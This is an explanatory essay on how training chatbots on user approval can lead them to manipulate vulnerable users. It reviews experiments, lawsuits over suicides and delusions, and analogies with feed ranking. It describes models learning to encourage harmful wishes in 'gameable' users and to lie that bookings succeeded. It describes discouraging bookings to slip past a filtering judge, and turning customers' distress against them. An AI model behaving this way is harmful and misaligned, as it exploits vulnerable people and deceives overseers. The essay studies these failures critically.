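Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Gameable users fared about as badly as when they made up a much larger share. In a forum post, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers suggest that the number of examples matters more than the proportion. If so, a large user base makes the problem worse. Nobody knows the true share of gameable users,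 but 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025 would be 10 million people. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) likewise found that a few hundred votes from one user could plant false facts in a model trained on user feedback.

Williams and colleagues also had a model trained with 10% gameable users write out its reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the model almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. In one deliberately extreme case, the user asked whether to take methamphetamine, and according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain it would kill them. The model advised against it in only one of 20 answers. Written reasoning is not always a reliable record of how a model reaches an answer, so this doesn't show that the model intended to manipulate anyone. But a developer who read the reasoning would often find concern for the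 user's welfare in it.

### Why standard tests and fixes fell short

The researchers ran the trained models through public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often barely changed, and the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model. The test questions did not include notes about a gullible user, so the model answered them as it would answer most people. In the comments under the forum post, the researchers guessed that adding such notes would expose the behaviour.

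Mixing safety training into each round did little to prevent the harm, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. In the therapy setting, it also improved the test scores, so a developer could have become more confident in a model that still encouraged addiction.

Filtering worked better, but not reliably. Before training, another model, GPT-4o-mini, judged each conversation and removed those it classified as harmful. Williams and colleagues tried several versions of the judge, including one with a long list of principles and one that graded harm on a five-point scale. Filtering reduced harm in some settings, but no version was best in all of them.

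In the booking setting, the judge stopped the model from learning to falsely claim that bookings had succeeded. The model instead learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A user would eventually discover that a booking was false, but might never suspect that the question about the weather was hiding a technical fault. The judge let these replies through even though its instructions had explained that users couldn't see the errors.

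The therapy setting failed for a different reason. The judge caught most of the harmful replies, and by the end of training it was rejecting almost every conversation, but the model still became harmful. Among the replies that passed, slightly more encouraging ones had received higher ratings, and training made the model far more encouraging than anything the judge had let through. Removing every harmful example is therefore not enough if the more encouraging of the remaining replies still get higher ratings.

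### How much did the set-up decide?

The researchers built the harmful preference into the experiment by telling the rating model that gameable users with a spending problem wanted the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend, while the other users wanted it to advise against overspending. The result shows what training does if some people approve of harmful answers, but it isn't evidence that they do. Ratings of Claude are some evidence that such people exist, but they don't show how many there are.

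Some other details of the set-up made this behaviour easier for the model to learn. The booking assistant was told that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one. In the advice setting, simulated users who chose the harmful action had a good experience and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to estimate how often it does.

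User ratings were also the only reward, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined theirs with other signals. Other rewards help, but ones that are strong enough for most users may be too weak for gameable users. Suppose that, in the invented example, a second reward scores the honest answer 0.8 and the validating answer 0.6 for everybody, and user ratings have a quarter of the total weight. The honest answer then scores higher for the 98, by 0.80 to 0.55, but the validating answer still scores higher for the other two, by 0.675 to 0.65. The honest answer scores higher for all 100 only if the weight on user ratings falls below about 22%.

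A further doubt concerns the notes, since a real chatbot rarely gets a file that describes its user as gullible. The researchers therefore tried less obvious cues in the therapy setting:

- They removed the notes and made it hard to tell the two groups apart from their messages. The model struggled when it saw only one message but had no trouble after two.
- They gave both groups identical opening messages, so that only the rest of the conversation could separate them. The model behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.
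- They made the only difference a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned to be harmful to people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes had described them as gullible.

These results show that a model can pick up almost any cue, but they don't show that a faint cue is enough to find a small minority of users. In all three tests, half the users were gameable. With that share and the ratings in the invented example, validating everyone would earn an average rating of 0.65, compared with 0.50 for being honest with everyone, so the model would lose little by guessing wrong. If only 2% of users were gameable, a cue that left as much doubt as the identical opening messages did would probably not be worth acting on.

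The researchers' main defence is that their argument assumes very little. If even a small share of real users would reward harmful answers, and a model can identify them, then training on approval rewards the model for treating them differently. The researchers also note that a test with real people would be expensive and ethically doubtful, because it would mean repeatedly releasing a worsening chatbot to the people it might harm. That is a fair reason for not running one, but the size of the effect remains unknown.

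Williams and colleagues also drew support from a study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead the people who evaluated them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that major bugs may explain much of what Wen and colleagues found. When they corrected the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. Carroll had reason to want the study to hold up, because he helped to lead Williams and colleagues' 2024 experiment. The three do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

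### Do larger models behave better?

Williams and colleagues also got harmful behaviour from three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, but did not test those models for targeting. The closest replication is *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026). The researchers trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and politics settings. Half the simulated users were gameable, and the researchers measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

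In the therapy setting, larger models tended to single out gameable users less. The correlation with size was −0.84, where −1 would mean that each model singled them out less than every smaller model did. In the advice and politics settings, larger models tended to single them out more, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72.

The settings differed in how a model could recognise a gameable user. In the therapy setting, notes described the user's weaknesses, as they had in 2024. In the advice setting, the model had to notice from the writing style that someone was looking for validation. Eshuijs and colleagues altered the advice setting step by step to find out which difference mattered. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and harm. Adding notes about the user's vulnerability had an unclear effect while the writing styles still differed.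 Once both groups of users wrote in the same style, larger models were again safer.

Explicit notes therefore seem to have made the larger models more careful. This fits the favourite-colour result, because a safety-trained model takes more care when a note describes someone as gullible, but not when the note is about the colour red. The added care also weakens the complaint that the 2024 experiment made targeting too easy by stating who was vulnerable. People who talk to a chatbot seldom describe themselves as easily persuaded, but they often write in a way that shows they want agreement.

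The protection came from safety training, not size. Two 7-billion-parameter models without chatbot training exploited gameable users about as much as the smallest chatbots did. The training method probably mattered too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same message, so training could only reinforce harmful answers that the model already tended to write. The 2024 method picked the best-rated conversations from a large pool, which gave an unusual harmful answer a better chance of entering the training data. Thumbs-ups collected from a public chatbot would probably resemble the large pool.

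Testing a model before this training gave little warning of how it would behave afterward. Qwen models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all treated both groups alike in the therapy setting before training, but the 4-billion one ended up worse than the two smallest models in its family. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would go wrong. A sycophancy test was predictive in the advice setting, where models that were less sycophantic before training singled out gameable users less after it.

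All these models are small and several generations old, and language models again played the users. Evidence on newer models comes from a different kind of experiment. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer service assistants, including recent ones from Google and OpenAI. They recorded which of two options each model recommended, then instructed it to push the other one. The customers' messages came in pairs that differed by one sentence, which might say, for example, that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue.

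Twelve of the 15 models used a customer's distress or money worries as an argument for the option they were told to sell. In one case, an assistant that had consistently recommended a $420 refund cited a customer's lack of money as a reason to take a $150 voucher instead. The instruction to sell raised this kind of pressure from the newest Gemini model by about 20 percentage points more for customers who were distressed or short of money than for matched customers without those problems.

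This experiment is not a replication, because it gave the models a motive through an instruction instead of training them on customers' approval. It shows that many recent models will turn a single disclosed weakness against a customer when they have a goal that calls for it. This behavior is not inevitable, since GPT-6.1-sol almost never pushed the option, and GPT-5.4-mini used money worries against hard-up customers less than it used comfortable customers' statements that they had no such worries. The open models also put slightly less of this pressure on customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject than on those who claimed to know a lot.

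### What a real chatbot knows about its users

A public chatbot has access to the current conversation and, in many products, a memory of earlier ones. Williams and colleagues used their notes about users partly as a stand-in for what a chatbot could learn over a very long conversation. For memory to help train a chatbot to single people out, the rated conversations would have to include the stored notes or enough of the user's own words to convey the same information. Someone who talks to the chatbot about the same worry every night supplies plenty of both.

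Studies have found that memory generally makes chatbots more agreeable, though whether it does so is a simpler question than whether it helps them pick out particular people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that user profiles increased inappropriate agreement in all 14 models they tested, although the increase was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found more sycophancy with three memory systems than when the model was simply given the old conversations. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories from a conversation. This may be because a short note preserves what a user believes but loses the reasons for doubting it, though that explanation is a guess.

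Information about the user does not always make a chatbot more sycophantic. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), it did not do so for GPT 5.1, and memory profiles did not do so for Llama 4 Scout, possibly because the model was bad at writing them. A chatbot with memory can also make a different mistake, confirming a memory it doesn't have, as it might if a user insisted that it had agreed with them last week. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this.

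The best evidence against targeting comes from *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026), which asked models the same questions with different user profiles attached. In 57.8% of the cases where personal information led to sycophancy, at least three-quarters of the profiles led to it on the same question. Only 5.5% of cases were specific to a few profiles. Personal information therefore mostly made the models more agreeable regardless of who the user was.

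This doesn't rule out targeting, because the comparison did not separate people who reward harmful answers from people who don't, and the profile made some difference in the remaining 36.7% of cases. But it suggests that a simpler problem is more common now. A chatbot that agrees too readily with everyone it remembers will also agree with a user who believes the neighbours are spying on them, even if it has learned nothing about who is vulnerable.

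## What harm to vulnerable chatbot users is documented, and can training explain it?

Some people have died by suicide, and others have become delusional, after weeks or months of talking to a chatbot. Lawsuits blame the companies for building chatbots that please users and hold their attention. For training on approval to explain such a harm, three links have to hold:

1. An approval signal shaped the model.
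2. The model behaved harmfully because of that signal.
3. That behaviour harmed the person.

No public case has good evidence for all three claims: that the chatbot behaved badly, that its training caused the behavior, and that the behavior harmed the user. Chat logs can show the behavior, but finding its cause requires training records, which companies rarely publish. Logs also can't show what would have happened to the person without the chatbot.

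### The cases and where they stand

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties who had talked for six weeks to a character called Eliza on Chai, the app that favoured replies likely to keep people writing. He was already deeply anxious about climate change. His widow believes he would still be alive without those conversations. Chai then added a message that directs users in crisis to help. The newspaper withheld the man's name. The public account is based on his widow's statements and the chats the newspaper saw, and no court has tested it.

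Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after developing a romantic and sexual attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. That October his mother sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google. The company denied the allegations, according to PolitiFact. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbot's output. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling did not establish what happened. News organisations reported in January 2026 that the parties had agreed to settle, so a jury will probably never decide whether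 the chatbot contributed to his death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and gave him practical help with his plans (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI, Altman Sued Over ChatGPT's Role in Teen's Suicide*, 2025). They also allege that it was "drawing him away from his real-life support system" (lawsuit, quoted in Los Angeles Times, 2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the chatbot occasionally pointed him to a crisis hotline, but also discouraged him from telling his family what he intended to do.

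OpenAI answered in court that the full chat history shows the teenager's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's claims that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the parents quoted his chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

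Seven more plaintiffs sued OpenAI in November 2025, four over the death of a relative and three as users themselves. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) sends twelve suits, including the Raines', to one judge in San Francisco. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). This step normally comes well before any trial.

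State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026. The attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the eight complaints as separate but coordinated, with long passages in common, and Florida's as based on similar concerns. The main allegation is that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents. The states say that the chatbot has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and promoted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They want civil penalties, damages and court orders requiring changes to ChatGPT, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

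OpenAI replied to the eight states that no system can be perfect and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). The nine state cases are at an early stage, and their claims are unproven.

The states' suits resemble earlier ones over social media. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the states sued after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. But a state can win a case about misleading claims without showing why a model behaved as it did or that it caused any particular death, so a victory for the states might leave all three links unproven.

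### Did approval shape these models?

The Belgian case has the best evidence for the first link, because Chai published its method. After the man's death, Chai co-founder Thomas Rianlan also told Vice that Chai itself had optimised the chatbot to be more emotional, fun and engaging, and that blaming the makers of the underlying model would be wrong. But Chai tested several reward models on separate groups of users, so outsiders don't know which of them, if any, chose the replies this man saw.

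Much less is public about the chatbot that Setzer used. If the settlement holds, a court is less likely to examine how Character Technologies trained it.

The suits against OpenAI concern GPT-4o, according to *Case Update* from the Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers represent some of the plaintiffs. OpenAI changed that model several times without changing its name, so which version a person used depends on the date.

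| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | OpenAI releases GG, a version of GPT-4o |
| 11 April | Adam Raine dies |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases HH, which it had trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins to withdraw HH and restore GG |
| August | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default model |

The withdrawn April update can't have contributed to Raine's death, because OpenAI released it two weeks after he died. GG, an earlier version that was also sycophantic, was live for only about the last two weeks of his life. His parents date the first harmful replies to January, when he was using a still older version. The Times dates his first conversations about suicide to March.

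In Raine's case, the first link depends on the Wall Street Journal's report that OpenAI trained updates to GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers. This training may have shaped the versions he used, but nobody has shown that it did.

HH doesn't explain most of the other harm attributed to ChatGPT either, since it was live for less than a week. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who used ChatGPT for many hours every day throughout the spring and summer of 2025. For most of that time, the default model was the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had restored, which few people were ridiculing by then. The first warnings also came before HH. In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe.

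According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states treat some OpenAI models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. That inference is weak, because a company that trains on clicks can produce a flattering chatbot without anyone intending it. This is roughly OpenAI's own explanation for HH.

Internal records would be much better evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyers in California expect to obtain terabytes of OpenAI's data. If the data include the reward signals and their weights for each version of GPT-4o, they could settle the first link for every plaintiff.

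### Would the models have behaved this way anyway?

Language models gave dangerous answers before anyone trained them on the approval of millions of users. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's language model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. ChatGPT did not exist yet, so there were no thumbs-up ratings from its users to train on. A model that predicts text can reproduce harmful material because its training data contained some.

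A chatbot can also pick up a role. Training text includes novels, scripts and forum threads in which lovers make desperate vows and friends promise to keep terrible secrets. When a conversation starts to read like one of these, the most likely next line may be one that fits the story. Chai had trained its model on novels before adding any reward for engagement, so it would not be surprising if a character spoke like a doomed lover. Setzer's conversations took place on an app built for role-play.

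Microsoft's Bing chatbot is another reason to take this explanation seriously. Soon after its release in 2023, it made threatening comments in long conversations and told a New York Times columnist that it loved him. Its users had barely had time to influence its behavior. Earlier training on human preferences may have influenced it, but people seem unlikely to have preferred the threats.

Long conversations are a separate problem. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" as a conversation went on. A model processes the conversation each time it replies, and after several hundred messages that text may influence it more than its safety training does, particularly if developers trained and tested it mainly on short exchanges.

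Even a safeguard that never weakened would be more likely to fail at least once in a long conversation. Suppose it handles 99% of dangerous messages properly. The chance of at least one bad reply is then about 10% over ten such messages and about 95% over 300. A chatbot can therefore direct someone 100 times to seek help, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did with Raine, and still give replies as harmful as those his parents describe.

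This explanation overlaps with the one based on approval training, however, because training can affect how long people talk. Chai's reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%. A company that trains a chatbot to keep people writing will get more of the long conversations in which safeguards fail, even if no single reply is worse than before.

Some of the behaviour may also come from rules that staff wrote. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to assume that users had good intentions, and that before launching GPT-4o it removed a protection that ended conversations about suicide. If that is right, the company's written instructions may explain much of what happened, regardless of what the model learned from users' clicks. OpenAI argues that Raine got round the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was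 building a character. An instruction to assume good intentions would make that easier.

The harmful behaviours probably don't all have the same cause. The boy's parents say that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed" when it encouraged and validated whatever he expressed, according to Courthouse News. Approval training could plausibly produce that. It is less clear why such training would lead a chatbot to discourage a boy from confiding in his family, though a chatbot that had taken on the role of his closest friend might do so. Practical help with a suicide plan looks more like a failed safeguard. Approval training could still do some harm there, since users rarely reward a refusal, as Meta found with heart reactions.

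The second link has more support for delusions than for suicide. Claude's users tended to approve of conversations that left them with false beliefs, and training on ratings like theirs could teach a chatbot to agree that the user has made a world-changing discovery. ChatGPT did tell people things like this, but that doesn't prove the ratings caused it.

The choice of model matters. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested both models with psychiatrists at Stanford in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at recognising mental health problems, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI changed too much between the two models for the comparison to show which part of the training caused the difference.

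Users liked the safer model less. According to four employees, Turley told staff that October that the model wasn't connecting with users, and declared a "Code Orange" over competition. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI evidently knew by then that making the chatbot less validating could lower users' approval of it, as the first two links would predict.

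### Did the conversations make people worse?

The New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation. It told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies.

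In cases of delusion, the chat log can provide some evidence for the third link. The recruiter's belief concerned a particular formula, so a reader can look for the message where the idea first appeared and see who kept it going. Someone prone to delusions might have developed a different one without ChatGPT, but probably not that one. Despair is harder to trace because the log contains no comparable evidence of where it came from.

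Cases collected by journalists or lawyers also can't show whether a chatbot raised the number of suicides. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and about nine in 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If its users were typical of the world's population, about 72,000 of them would die by suicide in a year even without any effect from ChatGPT, and many would have used it in their last weeks.

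The same arithmetic makes it hard to rule out that the chatbot causes deaths. A 1% increase would mean about 720 more deaths a year, spread over many countries, and would not be visible in national statistics. If ChatGPT prevented that many deaths, the decrease would not be visible either.

### OpenAI's estimates

After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people. It also estimated that 0.15%, or about 1.2 million, showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT". The two groups may overlap.

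These figures estimate how many people show the signs, not how many ChatGPT harmed. The World Health Organization estimates that schizophrenia alone affects about one person in 300, or 0.3%, so a service with 800 million users would have many users with psychosis whatever its chatbot did. The 0.07% figure is lower than that, but this isn't reassuring, because most users with psychosis presumably never mention it to ChatGPT.

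The figures also describe GPT-5, while most of the lawsuits concern GPT-4o, the model it replaced. There is no matching estimate from the spring. OpenAI's investigators had been looking for things like fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The same estimate for both models would have been informative, especially if it had followed the same people from one to the other.

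Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk. Studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. The lower figure would be 40 million of ChatGPT's weekly users. Few of them will ever have a crisis, but constant validation seems most dangerous for this group.

### Why the heaviest users fared worst

The largest study of ChatGPT and wellbeing found that, on average, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes, though this does not prove that ChatGPT harmed them. In late 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long trial with 981 people.

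Randomisation doesn't help with this result because the trial did not randomly assign people to heavy use. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* explains that the trial was designed to test the effects of features such as voice and personality, and of different types of conversation. How much someone used the chatbot depended partly on the person, so the heaviest users may have differed from the rest at the start.

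This could create a large gap. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 people are lonely. One in five of them becomes a heavy user, compared with one in 20 of the others, so each group has 40 heavy users. Half of the heavy users are then lonely, compared with 17% of everyone else, even though the chatbot hasn't affected anyone.

Comparing people with themselves at the start of the month would remove some of this problem, but it would not account for changes during the month. Someone who loses a job or a partner in the second week may spend their evenings with ChatGPT and finish the month lonelier, and the loss would have caused both. Heavy use may also make people lonelier by crowding out sleep and friends. Both could be true of the same person, since loneliness may lead to heavy use that makes the loneliness worse.

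The study's randomised comparisons were less alarming. A more engaging voice led to no worse outcomes than a neutral voice or text. People assigned to personal conversations were lonelier but, at moderate levels of use, less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people assigned to other topics. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that a month with a friendlier chatbot made no difference to emotional health.

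Neither trial is good evidence about people in crisis. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab excluded anyone under 18, which would have ruled out both Setzer and Raine. Only a small group showed strong emotional engagement, and the researchers warn that averages can hide effects on such a group. People who tended to become attached in relationships, or who saw the chatbot as a friend, were more likely to fare badly, though this too is only a correlation. The work also took place months before OpenAI released GG or HH.

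### People who were already in distress

Distressed people have good reason to seek out a chatbot because it is available at any hour, costs little or nothing, and lets them talk without anyone at school finding out. A chatbot that did no harm would still have many suicidal people among its heaviest users. The known cases partly fit this explanation. The Belgian man was already anxious about the climate, and OpenAI says Raine had thought about suicide for years.

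But earlier distress doesn't show whether a chatbot made matters worse. A person who is already at risk may be more easily harmed by a bad reply, and helped more by a good one, than anyone else. If ChatGPT did discourage Raine from telling his family, it may have deprived him of a chance of help, whatever had made him suicidal. His risk factors are a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT started his troubles, but a much weaker answer to the claim that it made them worse.

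Chatbots have also helped people in this position. Bethanie Maples and colleagues at Stanford surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and reported in 2024 that 30 of them said, without being asked, that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short term. The experiments are better evidence of an effect because they had comparison groups. The students' accounts lack a comparison group, as do personal accounts of harm, so it would be inconsistent to believe one and dismiss the other.

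Help and dependence can also be hard to tell apart. A former OpenAI researcher told the Times that when Replika began charging for erotic messages, upset users wrote on social media that they needed their companions "for managing depression, anxiety, suicidal tendencies". If they were right, the chatbot had been helping them, and a price change was enough to put that help at risk.

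## Which features of the feed failure carry over to chatbots, and which do not?

Training a chatbot on user approval repeats the central mistake of ranking a feed by watch time. In both cases a company treats what users do as evidence of what is good for them, and that evidence is least reliable for people in distress. Five features of the feed failure recur in chatbots, though the evidence is weaker for one, the loop in which the output changes the user. Six differences make the failure milder, worse or easier to fix, but none prevents it.

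### One behaviour, several states of mind

A platform can't tell from watch time alone whether a viewer lingered on a bleak video out of interest or despair. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of this problem for people whose wishes conflict. Their opening example is a party guest who has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved them, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. Refilling the bowl would be kind in the first case but would make matters worse in the second.

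The model splits each user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item tempts the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's wishes as what the user really wants. Two probabilities then govern a session:

- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants another.
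- *p* is the chance that an item tempts the impulsive self to carry on.

If *v* is the average value of an item the user wants, and *w* is the value of whatever else they could be doing, then:

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected benefit = (*v* − *w*)/(1 − *q*) − *w* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The *q* terms cover the videos the user wanted, and the *p* terms cover those they watched after having had enough. Suppose *v* is 2 and *w* is 1, so each wanted video is a gain of 1 and each unwanted video is a loss of 1.

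| What the platform offers | Wanted videos | Unwanted videos | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More videos worth watching | 14 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| More tempting videos | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Even more tempting videos | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |

When sessions grow from 10 videos to 14, the user may be better or worse off, and the platform can't tell which from session length alone. If the platform keeps making its videos more tempting, sessions reach 20 videos, by which point the user gains nothing from them. If it goes any further, the user quits, even though every measurement of session length until then would have looked like an improvement.

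The platform in this model aims only to make its users happy, but it fails because it assumes that people do what they want.

Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, extend the argument beyond self-control. They compare behavioural data to a submarine's sonar, where the time an echo takes to return is useless without the physics of sound in water. Similarly, a click or a long stare is evidence of a mental state only given a theory of how that state leads to that behaviour. More data will improve predictions of the behaviour but won't supply the theory. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, likewise argue that the algorithms are already accurate and that their designers need more psychology.

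An audit of Facebook described by Kleinberg et al. gives the theory some support. The news feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion below posts by friends from the user's own group, even after the researchers controlled for how much the content interested the user. Users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. Facebook's friend suggestions, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same bias.

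This result favours thumbs and hearts over watch time, because pressing a button is more deliberate than lingering. Han and colleagues chose hearts for Meta's experiment partly because they considered the sentiment unambiguous. A heart is positive, but users often gave one as a pleasant chat was ending, so Meta's chatbot learned to say "bye".

Deliberate ratings can also be unstable. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses two public collections of ratings to compare the scores that the same person gave to pairs of similar items. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in one collection and 36% in the other. Small differences between the items may explain some of these gaps, but others probably reflect a guess or a passing mood.

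Approval can also rest on a false belief, a problem that the conflict between impulsive and reflective selves doesn't cover. A guest who keeps eating crisps knows they have had enough. A Claude user who gives a thumbs-up when Claude wrongly confirms that the neighbours are spying on them has no such misgivings, because they approve on reflection as well as on impulse. The ambiguity of watch time carries over directly to training on continued conversation, which is a very similar measure. It also carries over to thumbs and hearts, but there the problem is more often a false belief than a lack of self-control.

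### Early signals and misleading averages

TikTok has a measure of watch time as soon as a clip ends. If the clip keeps someone awake that night, the data doesn't link the lost sleep to the clip. Users also tend to give a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up before they see its consequences. Some Claude users regretted sending a message to a partner, but only after they had sent it, when they may already have rated the answer.

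Loneliness can build up with a similar delay. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) points out that talking to a chatbot spares a socially anxious person the risk of rejection. This brings immediate relief, which the person may well approve of. But someone who talks to a chatbot instead of other people also loses the practice that might have eased the anxiety.

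Like feeds, chatbots are trained on a signal collected early, before users know how things turned out. Chatbot users, unlike feed users, sometimes come back and describe the outcome, but these reports are too rare to rely on, and a developer who trains only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings will ignore them anyway.

The problem with averages also carries over to chatbots. The distressed viewers of a bleak clip barely affect its overall figures, and a chatbot's most vulnerable users barely affect its overall ratings. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude. Suppose a new version lowers satisfaction by 40 points out of 100 in that one conversation and raises it by half a point in the other 299. Average satisfaction still rises by more than a third of a point.

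That example assumes vulnerable users dislike what is bad for them. If they approve of it, as two users in 100 did in the invented case of the bad plan, even their own group's rating goes up. Averages may therefore be more misleading for chatbots than for feeds. Ratings, unlike watch time, are presented as considered opinions, so a company could reasonably take a group's high ratings as proof that the group is happy.

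### Three loops through a chatbot

A feed shows more bleak videos to a user who lingers on them, and these videos may change the mood that determines what the user lingers on next. A chatbot can produce this kind of loop within a conversation, through its memory, or through retraining.

The loop within a conversation is the fastest. As Dohnány and colleagues describe it, a user voices a suspicion, the chatbot validates it in a confident, sympathetic tone, and the user returns with a firmer version. The chatbot then bases its next reply on a conversation that contains both the firmer version and its own earlier agreement.

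A small increase in agreeableness could matter a great deal in such a loop. As an illustration, suppose each round adds a fixed fraction *r* of the conviction that the previous round added. The total increase is then:

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

The first push grows fivefold if *r* is 0.8 and tenfold if *r* is 0.9. Nobody has measured *r* in real people, and conviction can't grow forever, but the arithmetic shows how training on approval might worsen a loop that it didn't create.

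Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another play the chatbot. In 300 simulations, the two discussed a worrying event at work for ten turns. Paranoia in the user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's, and vice versa. But the researchers had told the chatbot what manner to adopt, from inquisitive to openly reinforcing, so the result shows what happens once a chatbot behaves this way, not that training makes it do so. A language model is also a poor substitute for a person with paranoia.

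Two of the researchers also work in British mental health clinics, where they have seen similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis or mania. *The Psychogenic Machine*, by a separate team (Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025), builds on their account and notes that many people in the reported cases already had a mental health condition.

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) criticizes the name "folie à deux", a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share, because in the classic cases a psychotic person passes a delusion to a close companion, and a chatbot can't be psychotic. It adds that nobody knows what condition most people in the reported cases have, because there has been no systematic research. The objection to the label is fair, but it weakens the case for a feedback loop less, because the loop requires only that each side's messages influence the other's. Dohnány and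 colleagues also say they use words like "belief" about chatbots only as shorthand.

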